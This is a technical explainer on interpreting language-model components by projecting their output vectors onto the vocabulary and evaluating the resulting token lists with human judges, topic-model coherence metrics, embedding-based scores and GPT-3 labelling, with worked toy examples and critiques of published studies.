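# Scoring token-list explanations of language model components: coherence metrics, automated labels and causal tests

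## What does a token list claim about a component, and why is reading it by eye not enough?

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and predicts the next token, which is a word or piece of a word from a fixed vocabulary. GPT-2, the 2019 OpenAI model used in much of the work described here, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. The network gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one.

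Interpretability researchers want to know what the individual parts of a language model do. One method that takes little compute is to multiply a part by the last matrix in the network, which gives a score for every token, and then read the top-scoring tokens. In *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space*, Geva, Caciularu and colleagues (2022) found a neuron in GPT-2 whose list begins "drinks, coffee, tea, soda". The neuron may be about drinks, but that conclusion combines several claims, and the list alone supports only some of them.

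### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers, and most work on token lists uses the description of them in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021). At each position in the text, the model keeps one long vector, the residual stream (768 numbers in the smallest GPT-2). It starts as the embedding of the token at that position, a vector from a lookup table. Each layer then computes something from the current vector and adds the result to it. A later layer can remove an earlier contribution only by adding its negative.

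The model's last step uses the unembedding matrix, W_U, which has one row per token. A token's logit is the dot product of its row with the final residual stream. Since the final stream is a sum of everything the layers added, the logit is also a sum, and one can compute each component's share separately. Token lists are based on this decomposition, though normalisation complicates it.

Each layer of a language model has a block of attention heads and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which consists of neurons. A neuron has an input vector and an output vector. Its activation is a single number, computed by taking the dot product of the input vector with the residual stream and applying a nonlinear function. The neuron then multiplies its output vector by the activation and adds the result to the stream. Many newer models use a gated design. In this design, a neuron has two input vectors and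 multiplies the two responses together, but still has only one output vector (Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva, 2026, *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space*).

Attention heads move information from one position to another. One pair of weight matrices determines which positions a head draws on, and another pair determines what it adds to the current position. What a head adds depends on the token it draws from, so it has no single output vector to project. Singular value decomposition gets around this by rewriting a matrix as a sum of simple pieces, each with a strength and two singular directions, one for input and one for output. An output direction can be projected through W_U just as a neuron's output vector can. *Analyzing Transformers in Embedding Space* (Dar, Geva and colleagues, 2022) similarly splits heads into "subheads", each with a pair of vectors.

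The last kind of component is one that researchers add themselves. Single neurons often respond to several unrelated things. The usual explanation, summarised in the survey *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), is that networks represent more features than they have neurons by assigning them to nearly perpendicular directions. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a separate network that learns to rewrite the model's activations as sums of a few directions from a large dictionary. Each direction is an SAE feature and serves as the output vector.

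### From a vector to a list

The formula in its common form comes from Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*:

w = W_U · LayerNorm(v)

Here v is the component's output vector and w holds one score per token. The component seems to promote the highest-scoring tokens and suppress the lowest-scoring ones. The calculation doesn't require any text or running the model. It grew out of the "logit lens", which the blogger nostalgebraist introduced in 2020 to look at the residual stream partway through the network. Geva and colleagues applied the same multiplication to the output vectors of neurons, and Dar and colleagues extended it to all the weights.

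In the formula, LayerNorm is the rescaling that a transformer applies to the residual stream just before W_U. It subtracts the mean of the vector's entries, divides by their standard deviation, multiplies each entry by a learned weight and adds a learned bias. (A common variant, RMSNorm, skips the subtraction of the mean.) When the model runs, the standard deviation is that of the entire stream, which includes every component's contribution. The formula instead applies LayerNorm to v alone.

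Normalisation can change which tokens make the list, because its learned weights change the vector's direction. The division by a positive number scales all the scores equally and keeps their order. Dar and colleagues drop normalisation altogether on the ground that it changes only magnitudes, but that is true only of the division. Geva and colleagues compared the top 30 tokens with and without normalisation for GPT-2's neurons and found an average overlap of 64.5%, measured as shared tokens divided by all distinct tokens in the two lists. That is about 23 or 24 shared tokens out of 30. A reader would probably name the same theme from either list, but roughly one token in five depends on whether normalisation is applied.

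### A toy component

Imagined as a small example, a model could have a two-dimensional residual stream, a four-token vocabulary and a component with output vector v = (2, 0.5). The score for the token "cold" is then 2 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 1.9.

| Token | Token vector (row of W_U) | Score | Contribution to the logit at activation 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ice | (1, 0) | 2.0 | +6.0 |
| cold | (0.8, 0.6) | 1.9 | +5.7 |
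| the | (0, -1) | -0.5 | -1.5 |
| tax | (-0.6, 0.8) | -0.8 | -2.4 |

The token list is "ice, cold". The example leaves out normalisation because LayerNorm, before applying its learned weights, turns almost every two-dimensional vector into either (1, -1) or (-1, 1), which would make all components look alike.

Softmax exponentiates the logits, so only the differences between them affect the probabilities. At activation 3, the component multiplies the odds of "ice" against "tax" by e^8.4, or about 4,400, but the odds of "ice" against "cold" by only e^0.3, or about 1.35. So it greatly raises the odds of cold-related words against unrelated ones but barely changes their odds against each other.

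The sign of the activation also matters. GPT-2's neurons can take slightly negative activations, and in some cases Geva and colleagues found negative activations among the largest contributions. A negative activation reverses the component's effect on each token, so at -0.1 the toy component would lower "ice" by 0.2.

### Three claims in one list

Someone who reads "ice, cold" and calls this "the cold-weather component" has made three claims.

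| Claim | For the toy component | What would test it |
|---|---|---|
| Coherence | "Ice" and "cold" share a meaning | Examining the tokens, without running the model |
| Firing | The component is active on text about ice and cold | Running the model on text and recording activations |
| Promotion | The component makes the model more likely to output "ice" and "cold" | Changing the component's activation and measuring the output |

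A list can look incoherent and still accurately describe what the component adds to the logits, because coherence depends on what the words mean. If the second row of W_U belonged to "Tuesday" instead of "cold", the list would read "ice, Tuesday", but every number in the calculation would stay the same.

Whether a component fires depends on its input vector, which does not appear in the formula. Suppose the toy component is a neuron with input vector (-0.6, 0.8) and a nonlinearity that replaces negative numbers with zero, and suppose the four token vectors also serve as the tokens' embeddings. The neuron's activation is then 1 on "tax" and 0 on the other three tokens, so it fires only on "tax", although the token it promotes is "ice".

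Real components can also respond to one concept and promote another. Gur-Arieh and colleagues describe a feature that fires on sentences about competition in business and finance, and whose output side promotes the concept of war. Phrases like "trade war" and "bidding war" connect the two, but a reader who saw only one side would not guess the other. Gur-Arieh and colleagues therefore test descriptions of the input side separately. A language model writes some sentences that fit the description and some neutral ones, and the description passes if the feature's average activation is higher on the sentences that fit.

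Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, checked whether the top token in an SAE feature's vocabulary projection was also the token that activated the feature most. The two matched for 89% of features that fire on essentially one word and its variants. They call the remaining features polysemantic, and for those the figure was 12%. The test is strict, since a feature that fires on "cold" and promotes "ice" counts as a miss, so 12% understates how often the tokens a feature promotes are related to the tokens that activate it. But single-word features are rare, with only 364 among 294,912 in GPT-2 Small. For nearly all features, then, the top of the list is not a reliable record of what activates the feature.

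### Ablation, amplification and two kinds of effect

The claim that a component promotes certain tokens is causal, so testing it means intervening in the model while it runs. Ablation removes the component's contribution, usually by setting its activation to zero, to see what changes. Amplification raises the activation above its normal value. Gur-Arieh and colleagues do this by clamping it to a fixed high value. Amplification is called steering when it is used to control the text the model writes.

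For the toy component at activation 3, ablation should lower "ice" by 6.0 and "cold" by 5.7, and raise "the" by 1.5 and "tax" by 2.4. Amplification from 3 to 5 should raise "ice" by a further 4.0. Ablation measures what the component contributed on a particular text, so it changes nothing if the component was inactive there. Amplification still works on an inactive component, but it may push the activation to levels that no ordinary text produces.

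All of these predictions concern the direct effect, which is the change in logits that goes from the component to the unembedding matrix without passing through the later layers. One measures it by subtracting the component's output from the final residual stream and recomputing the logits. The total effect is the change after all the later layers have run on the altered stream. If the first component's output caused a later component to lower the "ice" logit by 5.0, the total effect of ablating the first component would be a drop of 1.0 instead of 6.0, although the token list would be the same. The two effects are equal only for the MLP in the last layer, since no layers come after it.

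The plain projection does not account for the later layers. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a study from the Transformer Circuits Thread, does so with a method called the Jacobian lens. Before applying W_U, the method multiplies a layer's activations by a matrix of their average first-order effect on the final residual stream, computed over a thousand prompts. According to the study, this reveals meaningful content in some earlier layers where the logit lens gives unreadable results.

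Because of normalisation, the projection does not give even the direct effect exactly. Removing a component changes the standard deviation of the stream, which rescales what every other component contributed. Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, measured the resulting error for the attention heads of GPT-2 Small on 1,000 sequences of 512 tokens. They compared the true direct effect on the logit of the correct next token with the usual shortcut, which holds the scale fixed at its value in the original run. The average error was 49% of the average size of the effect, and it was zero in a version of GPT-2 Small that they had retrained to work without LayerNorm. A projection from the weights alone lacks even the scale from the original run, so the "6.0" that is exact in a toy model without normalisation would be only a rough prediction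 in a real one.

### Tied and untied embeddings

Each token has an input vector, its row in the embedding matrix, and an output vector, its row in W_U. The two vectors are identical in a model with tied embeddings, but an untied model learns them separately. The example of the toy neuron that fired on "tax" assumed tied embeddings.

Lopardo, Harish and colleagues (2026) report in *Weight Tying Biases Token Embeddings Towards the Output Space* that GPT-2 and Gemma tie their embeddings, while Llama 3, OLMo 2 and DeepSeek-V3 do not. Qwen3 models with up to 4 billion parameters tie them, and those with 8 billion or more do not. The family name is not always enough to tell whether a model ties its embeddings, since *Kronecker Embeddings* (2026) lists Llama-3.2 among the tied models.

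In an untied version of the 1-billion-parameter model OLMo, Lopardo and colleagues found that a token's input and output vectors had an average cosine similarity of only 0.012, where 1 would mean the same direction and 0 no relation. Even after they fitted the best linear map from one set of vectors to the other, the similarity was only 0.574. In the early layers of an untied model, the residual stream still consists largely of input vectors, so W_U is the wrong matrix for translating it into tokens. Avrahamy and colleagues accordingly used an early and a middle layer in Gemma-2, which is tied, but only middle-to-late layers in Llama-3.1, which is untied.

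Tying the embedding and unembedding matrices does not make the dictionary perfect. The shared matrix in the tied OLMo resembled the untied model's output matrix (0.719 after a linear map) more than that model's input matrix (0.525). Elhage and colleagues also point out that we should not expect unembedding to undo embedding, because a token's embedding sent straight to W_U helps predict the next token. For example, "Barack" raises the logit of "Obama".

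### How people first judged the lists

The first systematic test of whether such lists mean anything relied on human readers. Geva and colleagues drew ten neurons at random from each layer of two models, which gave 120 output vectors from the 12-layer GPT-2 and 160 from WikiLM, a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia text. Drawing at random was a good decision, because critics later said that early examples of readable neurons were cherry-picked.

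The annotators, graduate students in natural language processing, looked for patterns that covered at least four of each vector's 30 top-scoring tokens. They described each pattern and classed it as semantic (such as mammals) or syntactic (such as past-tense verbs), with a further class for names in WikiLM. They associated 55.1% of the top tokens with a concept in WikiLM and 37% in GPT-2. These percentages are shares of tokens, about 17 and 11 out of every 30, not shares of interpretable neurons.

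The same annotators also read lists from random vectors with the same mean and spread as the real ones. They matched 22.7% of the tokens to a pattern in WikiLM and 16% in GPT-2, and found about half a concept per vector, compared with 1.5 for real neurons in WikiLM and 1.1 in GPT-2. The real lists are clearly better than chance, but annotators still found patterns in many of the random ones. Thirty tokens drawn at random from a vocabulary of tens of thousands will often include four that are vaguely similar. In WikiLM, whose vocabulary is full of names, every pattern in the random lists was a set of names. Semantic patterns are less likely to appear by chance. In GPT-2 they covered 24.9% of the tokens in real lists and 4% in random ones.

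Geva and colleagues think their figures are too low, because annotators see tokens without context and miss patterns that require special knowledge, such as "villages in Europe near rivers". Their figures could also be too high. One list on their published sample sheet includes "front", "ahead", "rear" and "prior", and the dictionary note beside "prior" defines it as the head of a religious order. The annotator still filed "prior" under positions and directions. That is very likely correct, but the annotator needed to have the pattern in mind already to read the word that way.

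A token list can look incoherent and still describe what a component promotes. The annotators also read lists for the complete output of an MLP layer, which is the sum of all its neurons' contributions on an actual input. Leaving aside stopwords and punctuation, they matched only 11.8% of the top tokens in GPT-2 to a concept, a smaller share than for random vectors. Yet the layer adds this sum to the residual stream, and the sum's projection describes the layer's effect on the logits better than any single neuron's list does.

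Reading also takes time. One vector took 8.5 minutes on average, so the 280 neurons take about 40 hours. All 36,864 neurons of the small GPT-2 would take more than 5,000 hours, and the 3.9 million SAE features that Cho and colleagues analysed would take one annotator 63 years of continuous work. The annotator would still have judged only coherence, since the procedure doesn't check when a component fires or how the output changes without it.

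## Can the coherence of a token list be measured without a judge?

A program can score a token list using only the tokens, their scores in the projection, and the vectors that the model stores for them. It could cover every neuron of a small model in the time an annotator spends on a few. But it is hard to find a formula that gives high scores to the lists in which a reader would see a shared meaning and low scores to the rest. Researchers who build topic models faced this problem long before anyone projected neurons onto a vocabulary, and they had mixed results with automatic scores.

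### Word lists before language models

A topic model finds groups of words that tend to appear in the same documents. Each topic gives every word in the vocabulary a probability, and people read the most probable words to decide what the topic is about. These top words are nearly the same thing as a token list, and for years researchers also judged them by eye.

Chang, Boyd-Graber and colleagues (2009), in *Reading Tea Leaves*, replaced inspection by eye with a test called word intrusion. They took the five most probable words of a topic, added an "intruder" that was improbable in that topic but probable in another, shuffled the six words, and asked people which one did not belong. Most people pick "apple" out of "dog, cat, horse, apple, pig, cow", but they can only guess with "car, teacher, platypus, agile, blue, Zaire". The topic's score is the share of people who find the intruder, which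 would be about one in six if everyone guessed. Eight paid online workers judged each set and were told to judge by meaning and ignore spelling.

The test covered three kinds of topic model, trained on articles from the *New York Times* and Wikipedia. The kind that was usually best at predicting the words of unseen documents did worst with human readers. Predictive accuracy therefore could not replace readers' judgments, which are slow and expensive to collect.

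The usual automatic substitute is normalised pointwise mutual information (NPMI), which measures how often two words occur near each other:

NPMI(a, b) = log[P(a, b) / (P(a) · P(b))] / −log P(a, b)

P(a, b) is the probability that words a and b both fall within the same short stretch of text, often ten words long, in a reference collection. Suppose "ice" and "cold" each appear in 1% of these stretches. If they appear together in 0.01%, as they would by chance, NPMI is 0. If they appear together in 0.5%, NPMI is log 50 / log 200, or 0.74. Words that never occur apart get 1. The topic's coherence is the average NPMI over all pairs on the list.

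After early studies found that NPMI correlated with human scores, topic model developers largely stopped asking people to rate topics. *Is Automated Topic Model Evaluation Broken?* (Hoyle, Goel and colleagues, 2021) surveyed forty papers on neural topic models, all claiming better coherence, and found that none included systematic human evaluation. *ProxAnn* (2025) describes the same reliance on automatic proxies.

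Hoyle and colleagues then ran the missing comparison. They trained one classical and two neural topic models on two collections, and had at least fifteen people judge each topic, either by word intrusion or by rating it on a three-point scale. One of the neural models scored clearly highest on NPMI. People were better at spotting intruders in that model's topics, but they gave higher ratings to the classical model's. Across topics, the rank correlation between NPMI and the human scores was between 0.17 and 0.48, depending on the task and on the text used for counting. The correlation between one person's scores and the average of the other people's was 0.75.

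A correlation of that size can still lead to many false conclusions. Hoyle and colleagues repeatedly drew two random sets of fifty topics, treated them as the output of two competing models, and looked for significant differences. Between 31% and 48% of the differences they found using NPMI did not appear in the human scores. Even the best variant of any automatic metric was wrong about a fifth of the time.

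Some of the disagreements are easy to understand. A topic of abbreviations from company earnings tables ("inc, 6mo, earns, otc, rev, qtr") had an NPMI of 0.56, because those strings always appear together, but an average rating of only 1.6 out of 3. A topic about city government ("city, mayor, state, new_york") had an NPMI of only 0.09, but every annotator found its intruder. Later work has also found the relation unstable. *When Lexical Change Misleads* (2026), which studies topics that shift over time, reports a correlation of 0.007 between automatic coherence and human judgement for one combination of model and collection, although each combination had only 20 topics.

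NPMI would suit token lists even less. "Cold" and "COLD" seldom occur within ten words of each other, and many tokens are fragments of words. A token list also tends to contain alternatives for the same slot in a sentence, and a writer who uses one often doesn't need the others. Interpretability researchers have mostly used the model's own vectors and scores instead.

### Four scores for a token list

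In *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, Liu and Deng (2026) score token lists by cosine similarity, spelling similarity and entropy. Avrahamy and colleagues use a fourth measure, kurtosis.

The cosine score asks whether the listed tokens have similar vectors. With e_i as the vector of the i-th token on the list, it is

cosine score = average over all pairs of (e_i · e_j) / (|e_i| |e_j|)

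The toy list "ice, cold" has one pair, with vectors (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6). Both vectors have length 1, so the score is 1 × 0.8 + 0 × 0.6 = 0.8. The score depends only on the vectors, so "ice, Tuesday" with the same two vectors would also get 0.8. It is informative only to the extent that training has given related words similar vectors.

The second score compares spellings. The Levenshtein distance between two strings is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one into the other. Dividing this distance by the length of the longer string and subtracting the result from 1 gives a similarity between 0 and 1. The list's score is again the average over pairs. The following example scores three spellings of one word.

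| Pair | Edits | Length of the longer string | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| http, https | 1 | 5 | 0.8 |
| http, HTTP | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| https, HTTP | 5 | 5 | 0 |

The average is 0.27. Capital and small letters count as different characters, so "http" and "HTTP" score 0. (The score Liu and Deng report for one list of capitalised variants is correct only if case is counted this way.) "Ice" and "cold" also score 0, because turning one into the other takes four edits and the longer word has four letters.

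Spaces also count as characters, and most tokens that begin a word include the space before it. The drinks list that Geva and colleagues found in GPT-2, "drinks, coffee, tea, soda", scores 0.10 without those spaces and 0.23 with them. The second figure is almost as high as the score for the three spellings of "http", and most of it comes from spaces that readers are unlikely to notice.

Entropy measures how evenly a component spreads its push over the tokens at the top. Liu and Deng apply softmax to the 100 highest scores, which turns them into shares p_1 to p_100 that add up to one, and compute

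H = −Σ p_i log p_i

The entropy H is 0 if one token has the whole share and log 100, or 4.61, if all 100 tokens have equal shares. Raising e to the power H gives a rough count of the tokens that matter, so H = 0.69 corresponds to two equal tokens. Low entropy counts as good, but the formula uses only the scores, so two meaningless fragments can have the same entropy as two synonyms.

Kurtosis uses every score in the projection, not only the top of the list:

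kurtosis = average of ((s − mean) / standard deviation)⁴ − 3

Subtracting 3 gives a bell curve a kurtosis of 0. The fourth power makes the result depend heavily on a few extreme values. In a vocabulary of 50,000 whose scores otherwise follow a bell curve, ten tokens at 15 standard deviations above the mean raise the kurtosis from 0 to about 9. A component that strongly affects a handful of tokens therefore gets a high value, and one that slightly changes the scores of the whole vocabulary gets a low one. The value is high whether the tokens are ten drinks or ten unrelated words. It can also be high when the component suppresses the tokens, because the fourth power removes the sign. Avrahamy and colleagues recover the sign from the skewness, which is the same average with a third power and is positive when the extreme scores are mostly positive.

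### Drawing a line without a gap

Liu and Deng started with 23 candidate scores for the SAE features of Gemma-2 and Llama-3.1. These included several measures of concentration besides entropy, the variety of the tokens' first three letters, and the share of tokens beginning with a space. Many of the scores were correlated with each other. Liu and Deng kept the cosine, Levenshtein and entropy scores because these overlapped only moderately, with average rank correlations between 0.53 and 0.69 in absolute value. They call a feature "semantic" if it passes a cutoff on all three, computed on the top ten tokens for the similarity scores and the top hundred for entropy.

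The score distributions mostly have one peak, so there is no natural place to put the cutoffs. If features divided clearly into readable and unreadable ones, each score would have two peaks, and the cutoff could go between them. After inspecting lists by hand at various values, Liu and Deng chose the median of each score at a layer two thirds of the way through the model, and used the same three cutoffs for all the other layers.

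| Model | Levenshtein, at least | Cosine, at least | Entropy, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.157 | 0.292 | 0.612 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.195 | 0.332 | 0.550 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.154 | 0.092 | 2.911 |

"Semantic" means different things in these rows. Both entropy cutoffs for Gemma are below 0.69, so a feature that promotes two tokens equally strongly fails, however closely related they are. Llama's cutoff of 2.911 corresponds to about 18 equally promoted tokens. A feature that spreads its effect over the names of a dozen drinks could therefore pass in Llama but would fail in Gemma.

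Averaged over layers, 24.0% of features pass in Gemma-2-2B, 25.6% in Gemma-2-9B and 20.8% in Llama-3.1-8B. It would be a mistake to conclude that a quarter of SAE features have a meaning and the rest have none. At the layer that supplied the cutoffs, exactly half of the features pass each test by definition. The share that passes all three would be 12.5% if the scores were unrelated, and could not exceed 50% if they agreed perfectly. A result of about a quarter mostly reflects the decision to cut at the median. Liu and Deng varied that decision, making all three tests looser or stricter together:

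| Percentile used as cutoff | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25th (loosest) | 50.4% | 50.5% | 33.4% |
| 40th | 32.3% | 33.7% | 25.8% |
| 50th | 24.0% | 25.6% | 20.8% |
| 60th | 17.9% | 18.9% | 15.4% |
| 75th (strictest) | 9.9% | 10.0% | 6.9% |

The choice of cutoff affects the comparison between layers much less than it affects the totals. Across this whole range of cutoffs, the ranking of layers by pass rate correlated at 0.95 or higher with the original. In both Gemma models, many features pass in the early layers, fewer in the middle layers, and more again towards the end. In Llama, almost no features pass in the early layers, and the rate climbs to over 50% at the last layer.

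The results probably differ because Llama, unlike Gemma, has untied embeddings, which makes W_U the wrong matrix for its early layers. Liu and Deng checked this by projecting each feature's input vector through the embedding matrix. In Llama the pattern reversed, with many early features passing and hardly any after the first third of the model. In Gemma the input side gave the same U-shape as the output side, as expected, since the matrix is the same and a feature's input and output vectors have an average cosine of about 0.8. An incoherent list from an early layer of Llama may therefore mean that a readable feature was projected through the wrong matrix.

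Two model families are weak evidence for a rule about tying. Gemma and Llama also differ in their training and in their autoencoders, which have 16,384 features per layer for Gemma-2-9B and 32,768 for Llama. The input-side results are also less reliable. Their entropy cutoffs are all about 4.60, and an even spread over 100 tokens gives 4.605, so the test separates nearly even distributions from very slightly more even ones. The ranking of layers is also more sensitive to the cutoff for these results, with correlations as low as 0.72.

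### Kurtosis and known concept neurons

Percentiles taken from the features themselves can show only that one list is more coherent than another. A stronger check starts from components that researchers already have reason to think represent a single concept. Hong and colleagues had identified such neurons in Llama-2-7B and OLMo-7B. Each neuron strongly promotes one concept, and removing it makes the model worse at producing knowledge about that concept. Avrahamy and colleagues compared the kurtosis of these concept neurons with that of random neurons from the same layers. The median concept neuron had a higher kurtosis than 90% of the random neurons in Llama-2-7B and 95% in OLMo-7B.

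That is a clear separation between the groups, but kurtosis is still a weak detector of individual concept neurons. Suppose 100 of 10,000 neurons are known concept neurons. A cutoff at the 90th percentile flags half of them (50), along with 10% of the other 9,900 (990), so only about one flagged neuron in twenty is a known concept neuron. Some of the 990 may be unlabelled concept neurons, so the true proportion could be higher.

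The check is also partly circular. The concept neurons are identified partly by clear patterns in their vocabulary projections, and kurtosis is computed from the same projections. A better test would use neurons chosen only by the effect of removing them.

One advantage of kurtosis over a cosine score is that its value for noise is known. In OLMo-2-7B, Avrahamy and colleagues found that median kurtosis was near zero before training, rose sharply early on and then levelled off, with the highest values in the middle and final layers. The model therefore acquired its high kurtosis during training.

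High kurtosis need not reflect anything meaningful. Tokenisers contain "glitch tokens", which rarely appeared in the model's training data and whose vectors can have extreme lengths. A very long vector produces an extreme score in many projections, and a single token at 30 standard deviations is enough to give a kurtosis above 15, more than the ten tokens in the earlier example. When Avrahamy and colleagues searched for high-kurtosis directions with ROTATE, their method for splitting neurons into parts, the search often ended at glitch tokens until they excluded them.

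### Same letters or same meaning?

Liu and Deng show a sample of the features in layer 27 of Gemma-2-9B that pass all three tests.

| Tokens on the list | Levenshtein | Cosine | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| freezer, refrigeration, ice, chilled, coldest, cold, frozen | 0.315 | 0.424 | 0.084 |
| Ex, ex, EX, exh, EXC, eks, exc | 0.330 | 0.480 | 0.463 |

Any reader would call the first list coherent. The second list contains strings that look alike, several of which could begin quite different words, yet it scores higher on both similarity measures. That is expected of the spelling score. The cosine score was supposed to measure which tokens belong together in the model, but it ranks the lists in the same order, so requiring a list to pass on both scores can't exclude the second list without also excluding the first.

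Counting such features is reasonable, since a feature that promotes every way of writing "your" has a narrow and definite role, and Liu and Deng chose the Levenshtein score to find variants of one word. Calling the result semantic is harder to justify. Chang and colleagues told their participants to disregard spelling, and Liu and Deng themselves told the language model that checked their labels to rule out tokens that merely share a few letters. The spelling requirement also works against lists with a broad meaning. The names of ten different animals have little spelling in common, so a list of them depends on shared endings and leading spaces to pass.

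### Resemblance by construction

Even when the words are spelled differently, a high cosine score can overstate how coherent the list is. Tokens get onto the list because their vectors point in roughly the same direction as the component's output vector v, so those vectors also point in roughly the same direction as each other, whatever the words mean.

An idealised calculation gives a sense of the size of this effect. Assume that the token vectors are isotropic, meaning that they point evenly in all directions, and scale v and all token vectors to length 1. If every token on the list has cosine c with v, then each token vector can be written as

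e_i = c · v + √(1 − c²) · u_i

where u_i is a random direction perpendicular to v. The dot product of two such vectors is c² + (1 − c²)(u_i · u_j), and the second term averages zero. The expected cosine score is therefore c². Tokens that have a cosine of 0.4 with v will score about 0.16 with each other even if v is the only thing they have in common.

For a meaningless v, c is small but not zero. In 768 dimensions, the cosine between a random direction and a token vector has a standard deviation of 1/√768, or 0.036. The ten highest cosines among 50,000 tokens average about 3.8 standard deviations above zero, so c ≈ 0.14 and the list scores about 0.02. (A common approximation for the single highest token, c² ≈ 2 ln(50,000)/768, gives 0.03.) A list of ten randomly drawn tokens would score 0, give or take 0.005, so a random direction's list would look significantly coherent by comparison.

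Real embeddings are not isotropic, and their deviations from isotropy mostly raise the score. Token vectors tend to share a common component, which makes any two of them somewhat similar. They also form clusters, so when "cold" gets onto a list by accident, "Cold" and "colder" are likely to get on too. Their lengths also vary, and because the projection ranks tokens by dot product, a long vector can reach the top with a modest cosine.

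Liu and Deng's cutoffs give an indirect idea of the result. The median cosine score at the calibration layer is 0.29 and 0.33 in the two Gemma models and 0.09 in Llama. Under the idealised formula, c would be about 0.54, 0.58 and 0.30. We can't determine from the medians alone how much of this comes from real structure in the features and how much from background similarity in the embeddings. But one cutoff won't work for all models, because a score of 0.2 is well below the median in both Gemma models and far above it in Llama.

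The remedy is to score token lists from random vectors in the same model, as Geva and colleagues did with their human annotators. A median over SAE features can't replace this baseline because it doesn't show how noise would score. It would also help to score the tokens with vectors that weren't used to select them. In an untied model, W_U can select the tokens and the input embeddings can score them. Lopardo and colleagues found hardly any resemblance between a token's two vectors in untied OLMo, so the selection method alone would be unlikely to produce a high score there.

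A topic-modelling study suggests that the worry is practical. *When Numbers Tell Half the Story* (Prouteau, Lareau and colleagues, 2026) compared six methods on articles in the philosophy of science. One of them, Top2Vec, forms a topic much as vocabulary projection forms a token list, by taking the words whose vectors have the highest cosine with the centre of a cluster of documents. Top2Vec had the highest automatic coherence of the six, at 0.72 to 0.80, but people did worst on its topics, finding the intruder among five words only 69% of the time. They found it 90% of the time with BERTopic, which had the second-lowest automatic coherence, at 0.52 to 0.62.

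The parallel has limits. The automatic score in that study counted how often words occur together, so it was not a cosine between the vectors that had picked the words. The confidence intervals were also wide, and the vocabulary was specialised. Prouteau and colleagues recommend scores based on embeddings, arguing that embeddings from a large outside model hold the kind of general knowledge that annotators bring. This is sensible for token lists, provided that the embeddings do come from an outside model.

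### Coherence without effect

Even a score that solved all these problems and agreed perfectly with human readers would measure only whether the tokens belong together. If the toy component's output vector shrank to a thousandth of its length, the list would still be "ice, cold", and the cosine score of 0.8, the Levenshtein score and the kurtosis would not change. But at activation 3 the component would add 0.006 to the logit of "ice" instead of 6. Entropy depends on the vector's length, but Liu and Deng normalise the vector first, which removes the difference. None of the four formulas contains the component's activation, so a neuron that never fires can get a perfect score.

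A component with a low coherence score can still be active. Avrahamy and colleagues point to neurons that regulate the model's confidence or process token position, and that work largely outside the directions that vocabulary projection can read. Most coherent features seem to affect their tokens. But when Liu and Deng removed coherent features from the running model, 12% of the removals in the worst layer changed the logit of the feature's top token no more than removing an incoherent feature of similar size did.

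## Can a language model label and grade token lists reliably?

A language model can label token lists much as a human annotator does, and it costs far less. The researcher puts the tokens in a prompt and asks for their shared theme, with "no pattern" as an allowed answer. For the toy list "ice, cold", the model might return the label "cold weather". The researcher then grades the label by using it to predict something that was not in the labelling prompt. For example, a judge given the label but not the list might have to choose whether "frost" or "tax" is another token that the component promotes.

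The meaning of a grade depends on what the judge predicts. If the judge predicts further tokens from the list, the grade measures how well the label describes what the component promotes. If the judge predicts which sentences activate the component, the grade measures how well the label describes when the component fires, and a perfectly accurate description of the token list can get a low grade. Most published grades are of this second kind, and most of the labels also come from activating text, so they are weaker evidence about token lists than they may appear.

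### GPT-3 reads the directions of GPT-2

In 2022, two researchers at Conjecture, an AI safety company, used a language model to label token lists on a large scale. They had tried the code released with an earlier paper on projecting weights into the vocabulary, and concluded that its published examples of readable neurons were cherry-picked. Most neurons seemed to them to mix unrelated meanings. They therefore projected the singular directions of each weight matrix M instead:

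M = Σ s_i · u_i · v_iᵀ

Here s_i is the strength of a piece, and u_i and v_i are its two singular directions. The researchers took the strongest pieces of the attention and MLP matrices in GPT-2 and projected the directions that lie in the residual stream. One attention head in layer 22 of GPT-2 Medium had separate directions for fire, ice, rain and dogs. The researchers estimated that 70 to 80% of the top 50 directions in the later layers were highly interpretable.

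They first labelled 960 directions by hand, 40 from the MLP input matrix of each of the model's 24 layers. They counted a direction as interpretable if about 70 to 80% of its tokens fitted one theme, and rejected lists with two themes. The labelling took six hours, or about 20 seconds per direction, a small fraction of the time annotators needed in the study by Geva and colleagues. Even at that speed, labelling 50 directions from every attention head of GPT-2 XL would take about 330 hours.

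So they used GPT-3 to label the token lists and check the labels. The first prompt was framed as a verbal aptitude test, with several worked examples and a list of 15 tokens to label. GPT-3 had to answer either "most of these words are..." or "these words have no shared semantic meaning". A second prompt contained the list and the proposed label, and GPT-3 had to judge whether the label was correct. A direction counted as interpretable only if GPT-3 proposed a label and then judged it correct.

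The researchers ran this on the first 30 directions of each MLP matrix in GPT-2 small, medium and large. The share of interpretable directions typically rose from 40–50% in the early layers to 80–90% in the later ones, and averaged about 70–80% in each model.

The second prompt was a useful filter because GPT-3 tended to invent meanings for meaningless lists. But it showed GPT-3 the same tokens again, so it was not a held-out test. The answers depended heavily on the worked examples. GPT-3 found a theme in every list if it was given too many positive examples, and in none if it was given too many negative ones. An example about fire could also make it label other lists as fire-related. The researchers had no correct answers to check GPT-3's against, and sometimes preferred its label to their own. They thought the final procedure still erred towards calling lists interpretable.

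Two worked examples in the prompts show how uncertain the standard for a correct label was. The labelling prompt gives "prepositions" as the correct answer for a list that includes "the", "and", "a" and several punctuation marks, although only 5 of the 15 tokens are prepositions. The checking prompt presents "no shared semantic meaning" as a correct label for a list that includes "balloon", "feather", "flying", "Wings" and "FAA", the US aviation regulator. About 10 of those 15 tokens relate to flight or wind.

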